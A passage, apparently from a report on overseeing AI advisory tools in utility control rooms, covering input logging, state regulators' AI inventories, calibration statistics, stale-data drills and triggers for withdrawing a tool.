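If only the advice is saved, rerunning the tool later may not reproduce it. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that AI systems are difficult to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, and on models that may give different outputs from the same input. The record for a language-model assistant should therefore include the documents and tool results the assistant received. Mermer and colleagues plan to give every retrieved passage a document identifier, version and timestamp, show these to the operator with the answer, and keep a history of changes to the document collection.

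Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping a numerical tool's inputs. A tool with 50 inputs that runs every five minutes produces about 5.3 million input records a year, or roughly half a gigabyte at 100 bytes each. Yet one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read. That was one person's judgement, but Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities.

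State regulators have begun to ask utilities what AI they use. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector*, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission began what Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls an audit of electric, gas and water utilities. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission's order gives them 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures. The order defines AI systems to include those that make predictions or recommendations, so it should cover forecasts and advice in control rooms.

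Utilities will then have to report twice a year, and the commission will use the information to consider future rules, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for a similar review, which would include how much human oversight each system has, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

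At this stage, the New York order falls short of an audit. An inventory shows that a company has a line-loading forecast, and a policy shows how staff are supposed to use it, but neither shows whether advice marked 90% was right nine times in ten or how old its inputs were. The commission could find out by picking a few dates and asking each utility to reconstruct what its tool displayed and why.

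### Monthly calibration checks

Each month, staff should compare the AI's stated confidence with actual outcomes, separately for fresh and old inputs and for ordinary and stressed conditions. Where an operator's action changed the outcome, staff need to simulate what would have happened without it.

A month may provide too few cases for a firm conclusion. Suppose the tool gives 30 separate pieces of advice marked 90%, so about three should be wrong. If staff investigate whenever seven or more are wrong, a well-calibrated tool will trigger an investigation in about 2.6% of months, or a 27% chance of at least one investigation over a year. Raising the threshold to eight reduces the yearly chance to about 9%. But if the tool's true accuracy has fallen to 80%, staff using that threshold will detect the drop in only about one month in four.

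Staff should therefore also keep a rolling three-month total. With 90 pieces of advice, a threshold of 16 errors would catch the same fall about three times in four. Forecasts made every five minutes provide many more cases, but their errors come in runs, so the cases are not independent.

### Drills with old data

Simulator drills show whether operators still notice old data after months without problems. Operators should know that drills happen, but not when. An instructor might freeze one meter's reading while its quality flag still shows "good", stop a whole substation from reporting, or deliver every reading 20 minutes late. Some drills should remove the tool so that operators keep practising without it.

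Engineers also need to test the warning itself on a copy of the control system. Suppose a meter reading is allowed to be one minute old, but the tool checks its age only when it runs, every five minutes. If the link fails just after a run, the operator may wait nearly five minutes for a warning that was due after one. The age check should therefore run continuously, separately from the AI model.

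### When to withdraw the tool

Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, argues in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026) that a confident wrong answer is a serious incident. He says a responsible team stops to investigate whether similar inputs also fail, but most teams log the error and move on because the model usually works.

Taken literally, that rule would shut down even a well-calibrated tool, since one in ten pieces of advice marked 90% should be wrong. It makes more sense for errors that the stated confidence can't explain. The company should agree on the triggers before the tool enters service, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running.

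| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool used an important input past its allowed age without a warning | Withdraw the affected advice at once and repair the age check |
| Errors exceed the monthly or three-month threshold | Remove the confidence figure and investigate; withdraw the advice too if it is no better than operators' own decisions |
| The AI model or the grid changes substantially | Stop showing advice until staff have tested the tool again |
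| Operators accept more dangerous advice in drills than the agreed limit | Retrain operators and revise the display |
| The log is incomplete | Restore it before relying on any further calibration results |

A shift supervisor should be able to switch the tool off immediately, without waiting for an engineer or the vendor. Every operator then needs a visible notice that the advice has stopped, and the next shift needs to hear about it at handover. The company can keep recording the tool's advice without showing it to operators, and compare it with what happens on the grid. This lets engineers measure whether a repair worked before operators depend on the tool again.
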